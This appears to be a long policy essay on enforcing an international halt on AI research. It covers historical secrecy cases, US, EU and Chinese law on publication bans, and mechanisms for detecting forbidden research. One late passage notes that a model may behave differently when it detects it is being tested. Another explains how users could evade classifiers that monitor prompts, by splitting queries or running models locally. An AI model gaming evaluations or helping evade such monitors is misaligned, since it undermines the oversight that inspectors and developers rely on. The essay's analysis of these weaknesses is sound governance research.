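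Since 1939, Europe had gone to war and Germany had occupied France, so the Paris team could no longer publish freely. Most of the remaining researchers lived in the United States or Britain and had a common enemy. The field had only a few important journals, and the American government soon hired many of their authors.

In 1940 Fermi's group at Columbia University found that very pure graphite would work in a reactor, and Szilard persuaded them not to publish. This secrecy may have had a large effect on the German nuclear project. In Germany Walther Bothe tested graphite that was less pure than he thought and got a discouraging result. The project relied instead on heavy water, which was very scarce. Historians disagree about how much the secrecy mattered, since the German project also had far too little money to build a bomb during the war.

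#### Flyorov's inference

The silence in American journals was itself informative. In 1940, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron. Early in 1942, while serving in the air force, he visited a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response, and he noticed that the leading American researchers had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

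Soviet leaders already had reports from spies in Britain, so the letter may not have changed their decision. But the inference was sound. If a field normally produces five papers a month, and papers appear independently, the probability of an empty month is e^(−5), or less than 1 percent, so someone who reads the journals can detect a secret research program without spies.

A publicly announced ban on machine learning papers would reveal less through the missing papers, because everyone would already know why they had stopped. Narrower censorship would reveal more, since a careful reader could work out what worried the censor if a government held back only papers on one kind of optimizer. The same thing might happen if a few well-known researchers stopped publishing while the rest of their field continued. Breit's committee could have made Flyorov's inference harder by letting the well-known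 physicists publish some harmless uranium papers.

#### The Nth Country Experiment

Less about nuclear weapons remained secret after the war. The bombing of Hiroshima proved that a bomb would work, and within days the US Army released an official history, the Smyth Report, that described the main routes to building one. From 1964 to 1967, the Livermore laboratory ran the Nth Country Experiment to find out how much was still secret. Three young physicists produced a credible bomb design from unclassified sources.

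The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment rejected a gun-type weapon, which fires one piece of uranium into another, as too easy. They chose implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. When they needed an experiment, they described it on paper, and a group with access to secret data told them what would have happened. This gave them better feedback than a real country starting from nothing might get, without the expense of running the experiments.

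The experiment suggests that by the 1960s a government could not rely on secret designs to keep other countries from building a bomb. Few countries have built one, in large part because the materials are hard to obtain. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime program, cost about $2 billion, most of it spent on plants that made enriched uranium and plutonium. Such plants are big and hard to hide, and they handle substances with few other uses.

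### Redacting the influenza papers

In 2011 two research teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison sent its paper to *Nature*. In December a US advisory board on biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but remove the details that would let someone repeat the work.

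This initially seemed an easy case for secrecy. Only two teams had the results, both had received US public funding, and the sensitive details were brief. The board also wanted to remove only those details, not suppress the papers.

The plan lasted about three months. Health agencies and flu researchers argued that they needed the details to look for dangerous mutations in wild viruses. The US government could not set up a workable system for deciding who in the world qualified and sending them the full papers, and it would have had to trust them not to share the contents. Many people already knew something about the results because Fouchier had described his at a conference in Malta in September. In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting favored full publication. At the end of March, after reading revised versions, the board voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper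 and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. The Dutch government required an export license for Fouchier's paper and then granted it. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June.

The researchers had more success in stopping the experiments. In January 2012 about 40 flu scientists, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in this kind of research, which they extended to a year. Few laboratories had the right containment facilities, and a scientist who broke the pause could not have published the results unnoticed.

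The experience with the flu papers suggests that pausing a small, visible field for a year is easier than publishing papers with the key parts removed. Redacting a paper on a new optimizer would be even harder, because the equations are its main contribution. However, one of the strongest arguments for releasing the flu papers was that many readers needed the details for protection. That argument would be weaker under a halt on AI development, since few people would need a more efficient way to train general models in order to defend themselves.

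### When secrecy lasted

| Case | Who knew at the start | What using the idea required | Main employers | How long it stayed out of print |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential cryptanalysis | Small groups at IBM and the NSA | An ordinary computer | IBM and the US government | 16 years |
| Neutron measurements, 1939 | A few teams in several countries | Uranium and laboratory equipment | Universities | About 2 months |
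| Plutonium papers, 1941 | Small American teams | A reactor and a chemical plant | Universities, increasingly on government contracts | 5 years |
| PGP | Anyone who downloaded it | An ordinary computer | None | Never secret |
| H5N1 details | Two teams, plus reviewers and colleagues | Virus samples and a containment laboratory | Universities with public grants | About 5 to 6 months after the board objected |
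| Weaknesses found by AI, 2026 | Staff at a few companies, plus officials | Not public | Private companies | At least a few months |

The secrets that lasted longest were known at first to only a few people, most of whom worked for a government or had close ties to one. Where the necessary materials were scarce, a leak did less harm. In nearly all of these cases, a censor could recognize the sensitive content. That was probably necessary for suppression but clearly not enough, since the neutron measurements and the flu mutations were easy to recognize and came out anyway.

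Only a handful of people may know a newly discovered machine learning method, which is about as favorable for secrecy as IBM's position in 1974. But a company usually wants hundreds of engineers to use the method, and thousands of outsiders are looking for something similar. A large workforce does not rule out secrecy, since the Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people and kept most of them from knowing its purpose. Even so, the Soviet Union obtained the bomb design through a spy among the few who knew it.

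The content a ban would cover is harder to recognize in machine learning than in any of these precedents. Physicists in 1939 could see the significance of a single number, and a cryptographer can check a practical attack by seeing whether it recovers a key, but a reviewer may be unable to tell whether a training method matters until someone has run it at scale. Cryptography is also a fairly distinct subject, so the NSA could ask companies to stop working on it while they continued their other work. No such boundary separates methods for general AI from the rest of machine learning.

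Advanced chips are machine learning's closest equivalent to plutonium. They are expensive, few factories make them, and a large cluster is hard to hide. But they have many legitimate uses, and companies have already sold millions of them. The amount needed for a given result is also much less stable. Physics sets a minimum amount of fissile material for a bomb, and decades of design improvements have reduced the amount needed perhaps a few-fold. The compute needed to reach a given AI capability may fall by that much in a single year. A ban on research would slow that fall and so protect the condition that machine learning now comes closest to meeting, which is dependence on a scarce physical input.

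Machine learning differs most from the successful cases in who employs its researchers. GCHQ's mathematicians had agreed to secrecy when they took their jobs, and the physicists of 1940 soon had secret work more exciting than anything they could have published. Most leading AI researchers work for private companies, and many are not citizens of the country where they work. A government could try to hire them. Paying 5,000 people $1 million a year each would cost $5 billion a year, which a large state could afford.

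But it would matter a great deal what the government hired researchers to do. GCHQ and the Manhattan Project kept ideas from outsiders while their own researchers worked as fast as they could. A state that copied them would keep new methods from its rivals and continue to develop them itself. Supporters of a halt want to prevent that development, so they need researchers to stop. The precedents for stopping are much shorter. The flu scientists stopped for about a year, and the AI companies have stopped their work on cryptography for a few months so far.

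## What the law allows a government to stop

Breit's committee, the NSA's review scheme and the flu scientists' pause all depended on voluntary cooperation. A publication ban would also have to bind people who refuse to cooperate, which requires legal authority. US law matters most because many leading AI companies and nearly all the large hosts are subject to it. It also gives speech unusually strong protection. The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids Congress from making any law "abridging the freedom of speech," and courts apply it to scientific as well as political speech.

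A treaty would not remove this limit. According to the Supreme Court's lead opinion in *Reid v. Covert* (1957), a treaty cannot give Congress powers that the Constitution denies it. When the United States ratified the UN's main covenant on civil and political rights in 1992, it entered a reservation rejecting any duty to restrict protected speech, because one article required governments to ban war propaganda. A similar reservation to Article VIII of the MIRI draft could leave the United States without a publication ban.

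### Prior restraint

A prior restraint is a government order that forbids speech before it occurs, such as an injunction against printing an article or a rule that authors need a license to publish. US courts are much less willing to allow prior restraints than punishment after publication. Someone who risks punishment can still publish and defend herself in court, and the public can judge the material. A prior restraint keeps the material from the public, so outsiders can rarely tell whether the censor was right.

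The Supreme Court has left a narrow exception for national security. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), it said a government could stop anyone from publishing troopships' sailing dates in wartime. In 1971 it refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Two justices in the majority would have required proof that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Lower courts have often used their test since.

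Very few machine learning papers would meet that test. An optimizer that saves a third of the compute does harm only if someone combines it with other improvements, gathers the chips and trains a dangerous model. A paper explaining how to build a dangerous system with 16 chips might qualify. But the government would have to show that the method worked, and to do that it might have to run the experiment it wanted to prevent.

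Licensing systems have to meet further conditions. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that the censor must decide within a short fixed time, that a judge must promptly review the decision, and that the censor must go to court and bear the burden of proof. Judges disagree about whether the last condition applies to every licensing system. Officials also need a clear standard for refusing permission, and "materially advance toward ASI" may be too vague.

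Court review would also add a lot of work. In the earlier example of screening 10,000 papers a month, of which 5 percent were restricted, the experts would block about 475 papers a month. If authors challenged a tenth of those decisions in court, judges would face about 570 cases a year, many of them about how a method behaves at a scale nobody has tried.

### The hydrogen bomb article

The closest American precedent involved *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article by Howard Morland about how hydrogen bombs work. Morland said he had used only unclassified sources. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the federal district court for western Wisconsin ordered the magazine not to publish the technical details. The Atomic Energy Act allowed such an injunction, and Warren thought the government had met the Pentagon Papers test as well.

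Some of his reasoning would help a government defend a ban on machine learning methods. He accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and skilled scientists. But he thought the article could give a medium-sized country "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys." He therefore considered it worthwhile to delay other countries, even if they would eventually build the bomb anyway.

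Warren also compared the two mistakes he could make. If he wrongly stopped the magazine, he would seriously harm a basic right, but the error could be corrected later. If he wrongly allowed publication, he might help cause a nuclear war. People who want to halt superintelligence make much the same comparison.

In June the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction. Two government reports, one of which contained all three key concepts, had been on open shelves at the Los Alamos library for several years, and newspapers had begun to print partial accounts. Warren refused in a second opinion, *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). He held that releasing the reports by mistake had not put them in the public domain, and that the newspaper accounts were speculative while Morland's was accurate and complete. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc.*,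 the government classified this opinion, so the defendants could not read it.

Other people then published the information. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator listing public sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, explained the secret in a letter to another senator, and one newspaper printed it. The government dropped its case, an appeals court canceled the injunction, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November. The restraint had lasted six months and 19 days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*.

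Warren's ruling carries little weight as precedent. One district judge's decision does not bind other judges, and no appeals court reviewed his reasoning. He also relied on a law Congress wrote for nuclear weapons, and no such law exists for machine learning.

### Whether code is speech

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein described an encryption method in a paper with equations, in source code (program text that people can read) and in English instructions. The State Department told him he needed an export license for all three. After he sued, it exempted the paper. A district court ruled for him in 1996 and 1997.

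The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a three-judge panel ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It found the licensing rules unconstitutional because officials had almost unlimited discretion, could delay a decision indefinitely and did not have to justify a refusal to a judge. The majority had "no doubt" that requiring mathematicians to get a license to publish equations would also face scrutiny as a prior restraint.

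The full Ninth Circuit withdrew this opinion four months later so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, though people often cite it as settled law. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. According to the IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*, the district court dismissed Bernstein's amended complaint in 2003 because he lacked standing, the legal stake a person needs to sue.

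Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website, which federal export rules restricted. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. It did not decide whether the export rules were valid. The rules had since been relaxed, and the court told the lower court to consider the new version.

The Sixth Circuit added that national security can outweigh free speech, but the government must show that its rule will relieve a real harm "in a direct and material way." Whether a publication ban can be enforced therefore matters in court as well as in policy. The government would need evidence that the ban delayed something dangerous or reduced the amount of research, but would not have to show that it could erase an idea.

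The third case was about DeCSS, a program for decrypting DVDs that kept spreading after a court ordered the magazine *2600* to remove it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that code can be speech but upheld the order. It reasoned that, unlike a recipe, which has no effect until a person reads and follows it, a program can decrypt a film at the click of a mouse. Because the law targeted what the program did rather than the information it conveyed, the judges applied a less demanding test, which required the order to serve a substantial government interest without restricting much more speech than necessary.

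| Ruling | Court | Decision | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Progressive*, 1979 | One district judge | Stopped publication of technical details | An appeals court canceled the injunction after others published |
| *Bernstein*, 1996 and 1997 | One district judge | Source code is speech, and the licensing rules were invalid | The government appealed, then relaxed its rules |
| *Bernstein*, May 1999 | Three appeals judges, 2 to 1 | The licensing rules were a prior restraint | The full court withdrew the opinion in September 1999 |
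| *Junger*, 2000 | Three appeals judges | The First Amendment protects source code | Still binding in four states, including Ohio |
| *Corley*, 2001 | Three appeals judges | Upheld the ban on posting and linking to DeCSS | Still binding in New York, Connecticut and Vermont |

The Supreme Court reviewed none of these cases.

### A paper, a program and a private lesson

The hardest publication for the government to stop would be a paper of equations describing a better training objective. The Ninth Circuit panel in *Bernstein* wrote that efforts to block the flow of scientific ideas would "strike deep into the heartland of the First Amendment." Even the dissenting judge, who thought source code was more like a tool than like speech, noted that the export rules did not restrict printed articles. The government could not easily rely on *Corley* either. A paper on a training method is dangerous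 because readers understand it and use the idea, so a ban would have to target what the paper tells them.

The government has a better case if the researcher posts a program, especially one that anyone can run on cheap hardware without understanding it. A teaching program like Karpathy's microgpt is closer to a paper, because people mainly read it to learn. Lawyers disagree more about model weights, which people cannot read. One article in Lawfare, a legal publication, argues that weights generally lack speech protection, while another argues that language models have a strong claim to count as pure speech.

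A ban that covered only programs would do little to stop a short method from spreading, because a researcher could legally publish the equations and a reader could have an AI system write the program.

A private lesson on a method contains the same ideas as a paper describing it. A law that punished the teacher afterwards would not be a prior restraint, but it would still restrict speech because of its content. Courts normally allow that only if the government has a compelling reason and no less restrictive way to achieve its aim.

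Two existing laws would help the government. Federal law makes it a crime to teach someone to make a bomb if the teacher knows the student plans to use it in a violent federal crime. And in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated foreign terrorist groups, even in peaceful ways of settling disputes. But both laws depend on who the student is or what she intends to do, while Article VIII would cover lessons to people with no dangerous plans.

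The government has more power over people who agree in advance to restrictions on what they publish. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writing for review. Security clearances could therefore be a useful way to control research inside AI companies. But courts do not always enforce restrictions that people have agreed to. In 1991 a district court struck down a clause in a federal research contract that required Stanford scientists to get permission before publishing preliminary results on an artificial heart.

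### Powers the US government already has

The Atomic Energy Act goes furthest in restricting what people can publish. Under its "born secret" rule, information about designing nuclear weapons or producing their materials is classified from the moment anyone creates it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Disclosing it is a crime if the person has reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. No court has finally decided whether the rule is constitutional when applied to private citizens' own ideas.

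Congress would need to pass a new law to apply the same rule to machine learning, and the definition would be much harder to write. Very few people work on nuclear weapon designs without knowing it, but a definition such as "all data concerning the training of general-purpose AI" would cover thousands of textbooks and the ordinary work of millions of people. Congress would also have to change the part about foreign nations, since supporters of a halt fear that superintelligence would harm everyone, whoever builds it.

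Secrecy orders under the Invention Secrecy Act already apply to inventions in any field. Aftergood's *Invention Secrecy Activity* reports that 6,471 orders were in effect at the end of fiscal year 2024. The government imposed 356 new orders that year, up from 125 the year before, and none applied to private inventors. The Navy and Air Force requested most of the new orders, and the NSA requested two. A speaker in the video *Your patent sucks* gave figures for fiscal year 2025 of 6,543 orders in effect and 18 on private inventors.

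The system still depends on inventors applying for patents. Nestor (2026) points out in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* that an American inventor may publish first and apply up to a year later, and that a 2013 change in patent law gave inventors more freedom to disclose abroad. Even an inventor who applies first may leave the government very little time to act. Google filed its first patent application on the transformer on May 23, 2017, and its researchers posted "Attention Is All You Need" 20 days later.

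To cover machine learning papers, Congress would have to require researchers to submit their methods even if they didn't want a patent, which would create a licensing system with all the problems above. Researchers would also need to know what to submit, but Nestor notes that the current list of sensitive subjects is classified and that the last readable version, which included inflatable boats, dates from 1971.

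#### Export controls

The Commerce Department controls exports of civilian technology that also has military uses. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog explains that "export" includes telling a foreign citizen in the United States about controlled technology, which the rules call a deemed export. These controls could therefore apply to a private lesson. According to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*, Junger worried that he might not be able to accept foreign students in his class.

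However, the regulations exclude most academic work. They do not cover information that has been published or submitted to a journal for publication. They also exclude courses listed in a university's catalog and fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily share and for which they have accepted no secrecy restrictions. None of these exemptions covers a company's secret training method, so the government could restrict which foreign employees may learn it.

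The Commerce Department could try to stop applying the exemptions to machine learning. It withheld them from encryption software after taking over encryption licensing from the State Department in 1996, though it still did not restrict printed material. Bernstein, who had already sued the State Department, added the Commerce Department to his lawsuit, and Junger challenged the same rules. The Commerce Department's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 controlled the weights of some advanced models but let developers publish weights without a license, because officials thought the benefits outweighed the risks, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*. The department began to rescind the rule in May 2025, before enforcing it.

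In June 2026 the department moved faster by sending Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement immediately, without the usual public consultation. Lawfare describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) called the department's claim of authority novel because it treated access to a model as an export. A similar letter could probably stop a company from sharing an unpublished method with foreign staff. It would be much harder to use against a professor's paper because of the exemptions and the First Amendment.

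### Bills in Congress

In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would go further, the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. It would prohibit trade with China in AI technology and intellectual property, and would bar Americans from doing AI research in China or with a broad range of Chinese organizations. People who broke the trade rules could face up to 20 years in prison under existing export law. Critics warned that the bill's wording might cover open publication, since readers in China can download a paper or program from a public website. The Senate sent the bill to committee, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in January 2027.

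The SAFE Research Act would instead have denied federal research money to scientists who had recently worked with organizations linked to China and other rival countries, including as co-authors. The House of Representatives added it to its annual defense bill in September 2025, but negotiators dropped it from the final version in December after universities and scientists objected. A funding condition is easier to defend in court than a criminal ban and could still discourage many academics from sharing their work, but it has no effect on companies that take no federal research money.

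Both bills aimed to keep research from China. Americans could still have developed more efficient methods and shared them at home, as long as they didn't share them with the foreigners the bills covered. Senator Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence is closer to what MIRI wants, but it faces the same First Amendment limits if it restricts publishing.

### The European Union

European law protects research more explicitly than the US Constitution does, but it gives governments more room to restrict it. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights provides that scientific research shall be free of constraint. Governments may limit that freedom by law if the limit is necessary and proportionate. A court would therefore weigh the danger of publication against the loss to science, without starting from a heavy presumption against the government.

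Prior restraints are also easier to obtain. Every EU country is party to the European Convention on Human Rights, whose court examines such restraints closely but does not forbid them. In 1991 the court ruled on British injunctions against newspaper reports about *Spycatcher*, the memoir of a former intelligence officer. It accepted the injunctions for the period before the book was published in the United States, but found that they violated free speech once the secrets were public.

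The EU's dual-use regulation controls exports of civilian technology with military uses, including files sent abroad electronically. Like the American rules, it exempts information in the public domain and basic scientific research. The research exemption covers work aimed at understanding fundamental principles, so it might not cover an optimizer designed to make training cheaper. General training methods are not on the EU's control list, but a member state can require licenses for unlisted items to protect public security.

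The Dutch bird flu case shows how uncertain the exemptions are. After Fouchier got his export license, his employer asked a court to rule that he had never needed one. The court sided with the government in 2013, but an appeals court set the ruling aside two years later without deciding whether he had needed the license.

The EU's AI Act would not stop researchers from publishing methods, since it exempts models that developers build and use only for scientific research. To ban publication across the EU, member states would have to agree on a new law or each pass their own.

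### China

China's constitution also promises freedom of scientific research, but Chinese courts cannot strike down a law for violating it. The government could therefore impose a publication ban much more quickly than the United States or the EU.

China already has several legal tools for restricting publication. Companies need a license to export technologies on a restricted list, and in 2020 the government added personalized recommendation algorithms to that list, which gave the government a veto over a sale of TikTok. The list applies to transfers through trade, investment and technical cooperation, so its effect on a freely posted paper is unclear. State secrecy law is broader. It covers science and technology, and a 2024 revision requires internet companies to stop the spread of suspected secrets and report them.

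Chinese authorities have also reviewed scientific papers and code before release. In 2020, two universities posted notices that papers on the origin of Covid-19 needed approval from central government officials before submission. In May 2022, the code-hosting site Gitee closed many public repositories without warning and said it would review their contents before making them public again. The Gitee case suggests that a government can impose screening on code if it is willing to interrupt a great deal of harmless work.

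China has not used these powers to stop its companies from publishing AI methods, and DeepSeek's papers are among the field's most influential. If China did, it could punish authors in China and remove their work from Chinese websites, but it could not make a foreign host delete a copy.

### Authority and power can come apart

The *Progressive* case shows that a government can have legal authority without the practical power to keep a secret. The government had a specific statute, a willing judge and an injunction that the magazine obeyed, but none of these helped once other newspapers had the information. The British government likewise could not keep the contents of *Spycatcher* secret once travelers brought copies home from the United States.

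Governments can also have practical power without clear legal authority. In June 2026 the White House set up a pre-release review of powerful AI models. The review is officially voluntary, but HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) says it is backed by the threat of immediate export controls. The pause in cryptography research later that year was also requested, and the legal basis for the request is unclear.

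A company has good reasons to accept such requests even if it thinks it would win in court. It may want government contracts, export licenses or protection from harsher rules, and a lawsuit could take years. It might also lose. Cremean (2025) argues that courts generally uphold agencies' export decisions.

Informal pressure works less well on people who need little from the government. In the 1990s, large software companies mostly obeyed the encryption rules and lobbied to change them, while a law professor and Bernstein, then a graduate student, sued the government. The EFF, which supported Bernstein's lawsuit, already opposes export controls on language models and would probably help researchers challenge a ban.

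## Detecting forbidden research and publication

A government with the legal authority to ban research would still have to find out who was doing it. Scher lists 28 mechanisms that could help under an agreement like the MIRI draft. Some exist already, others need a lot of engineering first, and a few might look undesirable on closer study.

Scher considers three kinds of violator. A state might run a secret project with excellent security and its own hidden data centers. Known developers such as OpenAI and DeepSeek have the most skill but generally obey the law. Rogue academics and other researchers with few resources may act out of conviction. They would probably progress either slowly, through many people's contributions, or by finding a completely new approach. A known company can admit inspectors, but a secret project must be discovered before anyone can inspect it.

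| Target | Mechanisms | Examples | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants, sting operations | Small groups of loyal people |
| Declared high-risk organizations | 12 | Automated code review, embedded auditors, review of plans and papers | Anyone who has not declared |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training code, monitoring of what AI systems are asked to do | Chips that inspectors have not found |
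| Spread of AI systems and methods | 3 | Keeping AI systems that can do AI research from being built or copied | Whatever has already spread |

Five of the 28 would not verify anything in the usual sense. For example, world leaders could publicly declare that working on a secret AI project is a serious offense, even under orders. This could make such a project harder to staff, though it would not detect one.

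### Whistleblowers, intelligence and interviews

Scher ranks whistleblowers first among ways to find covert projects. They can report conversations and whiteboard drawings, which satellites and financial investigators can't detect. The closest model for rewarding them is a US Securities and Exchange Commission program that pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties the agency collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

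Article X of the MIRI draft would protect whistleblowers by canceling confidentiality agreements that forbid their reports, prohibiting retaliation, and having member states offer them and their families asylum. As precedents for the asylum offer, Scher and colleagues cite a 1949 US law that let in up to a hundred defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law that allowed up to 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union.

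Rewarding informants with a share of the fine suits companies better than small groups. A bank can pay a fine of hundreds of millions of dollars, but a graduate student can pay little, so a government would have to fund the reward itself. Scher and colleagues left payments to informants out of their draft and noted that people might see such payments as bribes to betray one's country.

Whistleblowing also works much better against large projects than small ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's staff. If each had a 1 percent chance of reporting a violation in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be 94 percent, compared with 5 percent for a group of five. Baker and colleagues warn that a government could restrict a secret project to a few people it had vetted and kept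 under surveillance, and that AI systems could reduce the number of people the project needs.

A state could also stop its scientists from contacting inspectors. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues suggest that employees take turns visiting an office the inspectors control, with every visit the same length so that nobody can tell who talked. This is a good solution for a company whose staff are known, but a secret laboratory would not send anyone.

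#### Intelligence on researchers

Intelligence agencies can start with people known to have the relevant skills. They can intercept messages, recruit informants, and look for payments that suggest someone is renting chips or hiring researchers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that covert AI projects are expensive and might leave a substantial money trail. That helps agencies find a project that buys thousands of chips, but a purchase of 16 H100s for half a million dollars would look like ordinary grant-funded research.

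Finding violators whom nobody suspects is harder. Agencies have found secret weapons programs before, but AI research leaves fewer traces, since chips and data centers are the only inputs with a notable physical footprint. One cheap method is to read what scientists publish, as Flyorov did in 1942. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, does this systematically. Reading publications can detect people who publish or suddenly stop publishing, but it misses those who never published.

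#### Interviews

Inspectors could also ask researchers whether they had done restricted research since the ban began. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its inspectors the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit. Interviewers can compare colleagues' accounts for contradictions, but they will miss people who lie well.

Interviewing the 5,000 or so technical staff at leading AI companies twice a year would take about 100 interviewers, if each interview required two interviewers for a day. Interviewing the 70,000 people who attend the top conferences at the same rate would take about 1,400.

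Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would conduct the interviews, and the researcher's own government could oversee them to prevent misconduct. This protects her from foreign interrogators, but it also means that an official of her government may be in the room when the interviewers ask her whether that government has a secret project.

Scher suggests funding research on lie detection, while Baker and colleagues decline to recommend it because governments could abuse it. Current polygraphs are not reliable enough to settle whether someone broke the rules. Suppose inspectors test 5,000 researchers, of whom 20 have broken the rules, with a test that is right 80 percent of the time. It would catch 16 of the 20 and wrongly flag 996 others. Scher would use a failed test only as a reason to investigate further, but that would still mean investigating those 996 innocent people.

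### Reviews inside known organizations

Organizations whose research comes close to what the ban forbids would have to declare themselves and accept monitoring. Their researchers could register plans in advance, much as medical researchers need approval before testing a drug on people. Scher thinks this would mainly prevent accidental violations. It would also make it harder for researchers who had not registered a project to use the common excuse that they misunderstood the rules. If a registered project turned out to be forbidden, the mistake would be the regulator's. Registration would not help with unplanned discoveries.

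A second review before publication could catch some of those discoveries. The legal precedents are the Atomic Energy Act and the Invention Secrecy Act. Reviewing only high-risk researchers would be much less work than screening everything on arXiv, though it would miss a good idea from an unknown student. Many programmers develop software in public, where each edit is visible at once, and high-risk projects would have to stop doing this. By the time a paper reaches the reviewer, the authors already know the method and may have told their friends. Scher ranks this review eighth of the twelve mechanisms for declared organizations.

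#### Automated code review

The first item on that list is AI review of all an organization's code, which could extend to experiment logs and research documents. This would detect a method when someone first implemented it, often months before a paper described it. Because the review would miss whiteboard discussions and programs on personal laptops, Scher also considers monitoring software on work devices and secure offices that ban personal devices.

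Programmers already use AI tools such as Claude Code Review and Cursor's Bugbot to look for errors in code. These are imperfect precedents for AI inspection because a programmer wants the tool to succeed, while a violator would write code to confuse it. Still, an AI inspection system could report only what human inspectors need to know, so a company could keep most of its secrets from them.

#### Embedded auditors

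A human auditor can ask follow-up questions and notice that a team has stopped talking about its work. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Their task is easier than a laboratory auditor's would be, because a reactor's instruments have known safe ranges, while the auditor would have to judge whether an unfamiliar idea was forbidden.

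The reactor inspectors also work for their own country's regulator, whereas the MIRI draft would place auditors from the United States and China in selected organizations. A Chinese official might therefore watch researchers at an American company, and those researchers' methods would become very valuable if the agreement later collapsed.

#### Testing the finished models

Inspectors could look for signs of forbidden research by testing new models. If an agreement limits both compute and research, a model that is much better than expected suggests that someone has found a better method or used more chips than declared. But nobody can predict capabilities precisely enough for this to count as proof, and a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Inspectors would also need access to the model, so they could not test one that a secret project kept to itself.

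### Monitoring what AI systems are asked to do

AI systems now do a good deal of research, so a violator may describe her idea to one before telling any person. Classifiers could monitor users' prompts and the system's tool use and answers. Several companies already do this to stop people from getting help with biological weapons. Scher thinks it would be fairly easy to add AI research to the list of forbidden uses, but much harder to prove to foreign inspectors that the monitoring covers everything.

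A careful user could break the project into harmless-looking questions about statistics, or say that her optimizer was for a medical application. She could also run a downloaded model on her own chips, where nobody else would see her questions. Running a model takes relatively few chips, so inspectors could be confident of detecting this only if they monitored almost every relevant cluster.

A stricter alternative is to let chips run only approved models. The nearest precedent is digital rights management, the technology meant to stop people from copying films and music. It has a poor record, and programs such as DeCSS defeated it.

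Reading what AI agents write to each other raises fewer political objections than reading people's messages. As agents take over more of the research, more of it will pass through systems that someone can log.

### The domestic agency and challenge inspections

Article IX of the MIRI draft would have each country set up or choose an agency to run its part of the system. The agency would keep in touch with researchers whose work is close to what is forbidden and tell them where the limits are, impose penalties, and operate the secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries.

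International officials could also monitor the employment of people who had worked on restricted topics or were working on related ones. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, established in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs. The center gave them a good reason to stay out of weapons work and also made it possible to keep track of them. Employment records might reveal that several well-known researchers had left their jobs without obvious new ones, but not that someone was working on an optimizer in the evenings. *Article IX* on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book also proposes monitoring researchers' whereabouts.

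If there were credible evidence of a violation, a country could request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Under Article X, the host would have to grant access within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. They would be much better suited to finding hidden data centers than hidden research, because it is hard to remove a thousand chips unnoticed, while a laboratory can delete its files in 24 hours and a search at the gate will not find a formula that a researcher has memorized.

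For small groups, Scher proposes international search warrants covering homes, files and computers. Researchers usually write down their ideas and results, so there would often be evidence to find. A judge appointed with the host country's consent could approve each warrant. In the United States, any search would still have to satisfy the Fourth Amendment.

#### Who can block an inspection

The MIRI draft requires consensus on its Executive Council before an inspection. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, so each could veto inspections on its own territory. *Article X* on the book's website requires only a majority, which would remove the veto if the council had more members.

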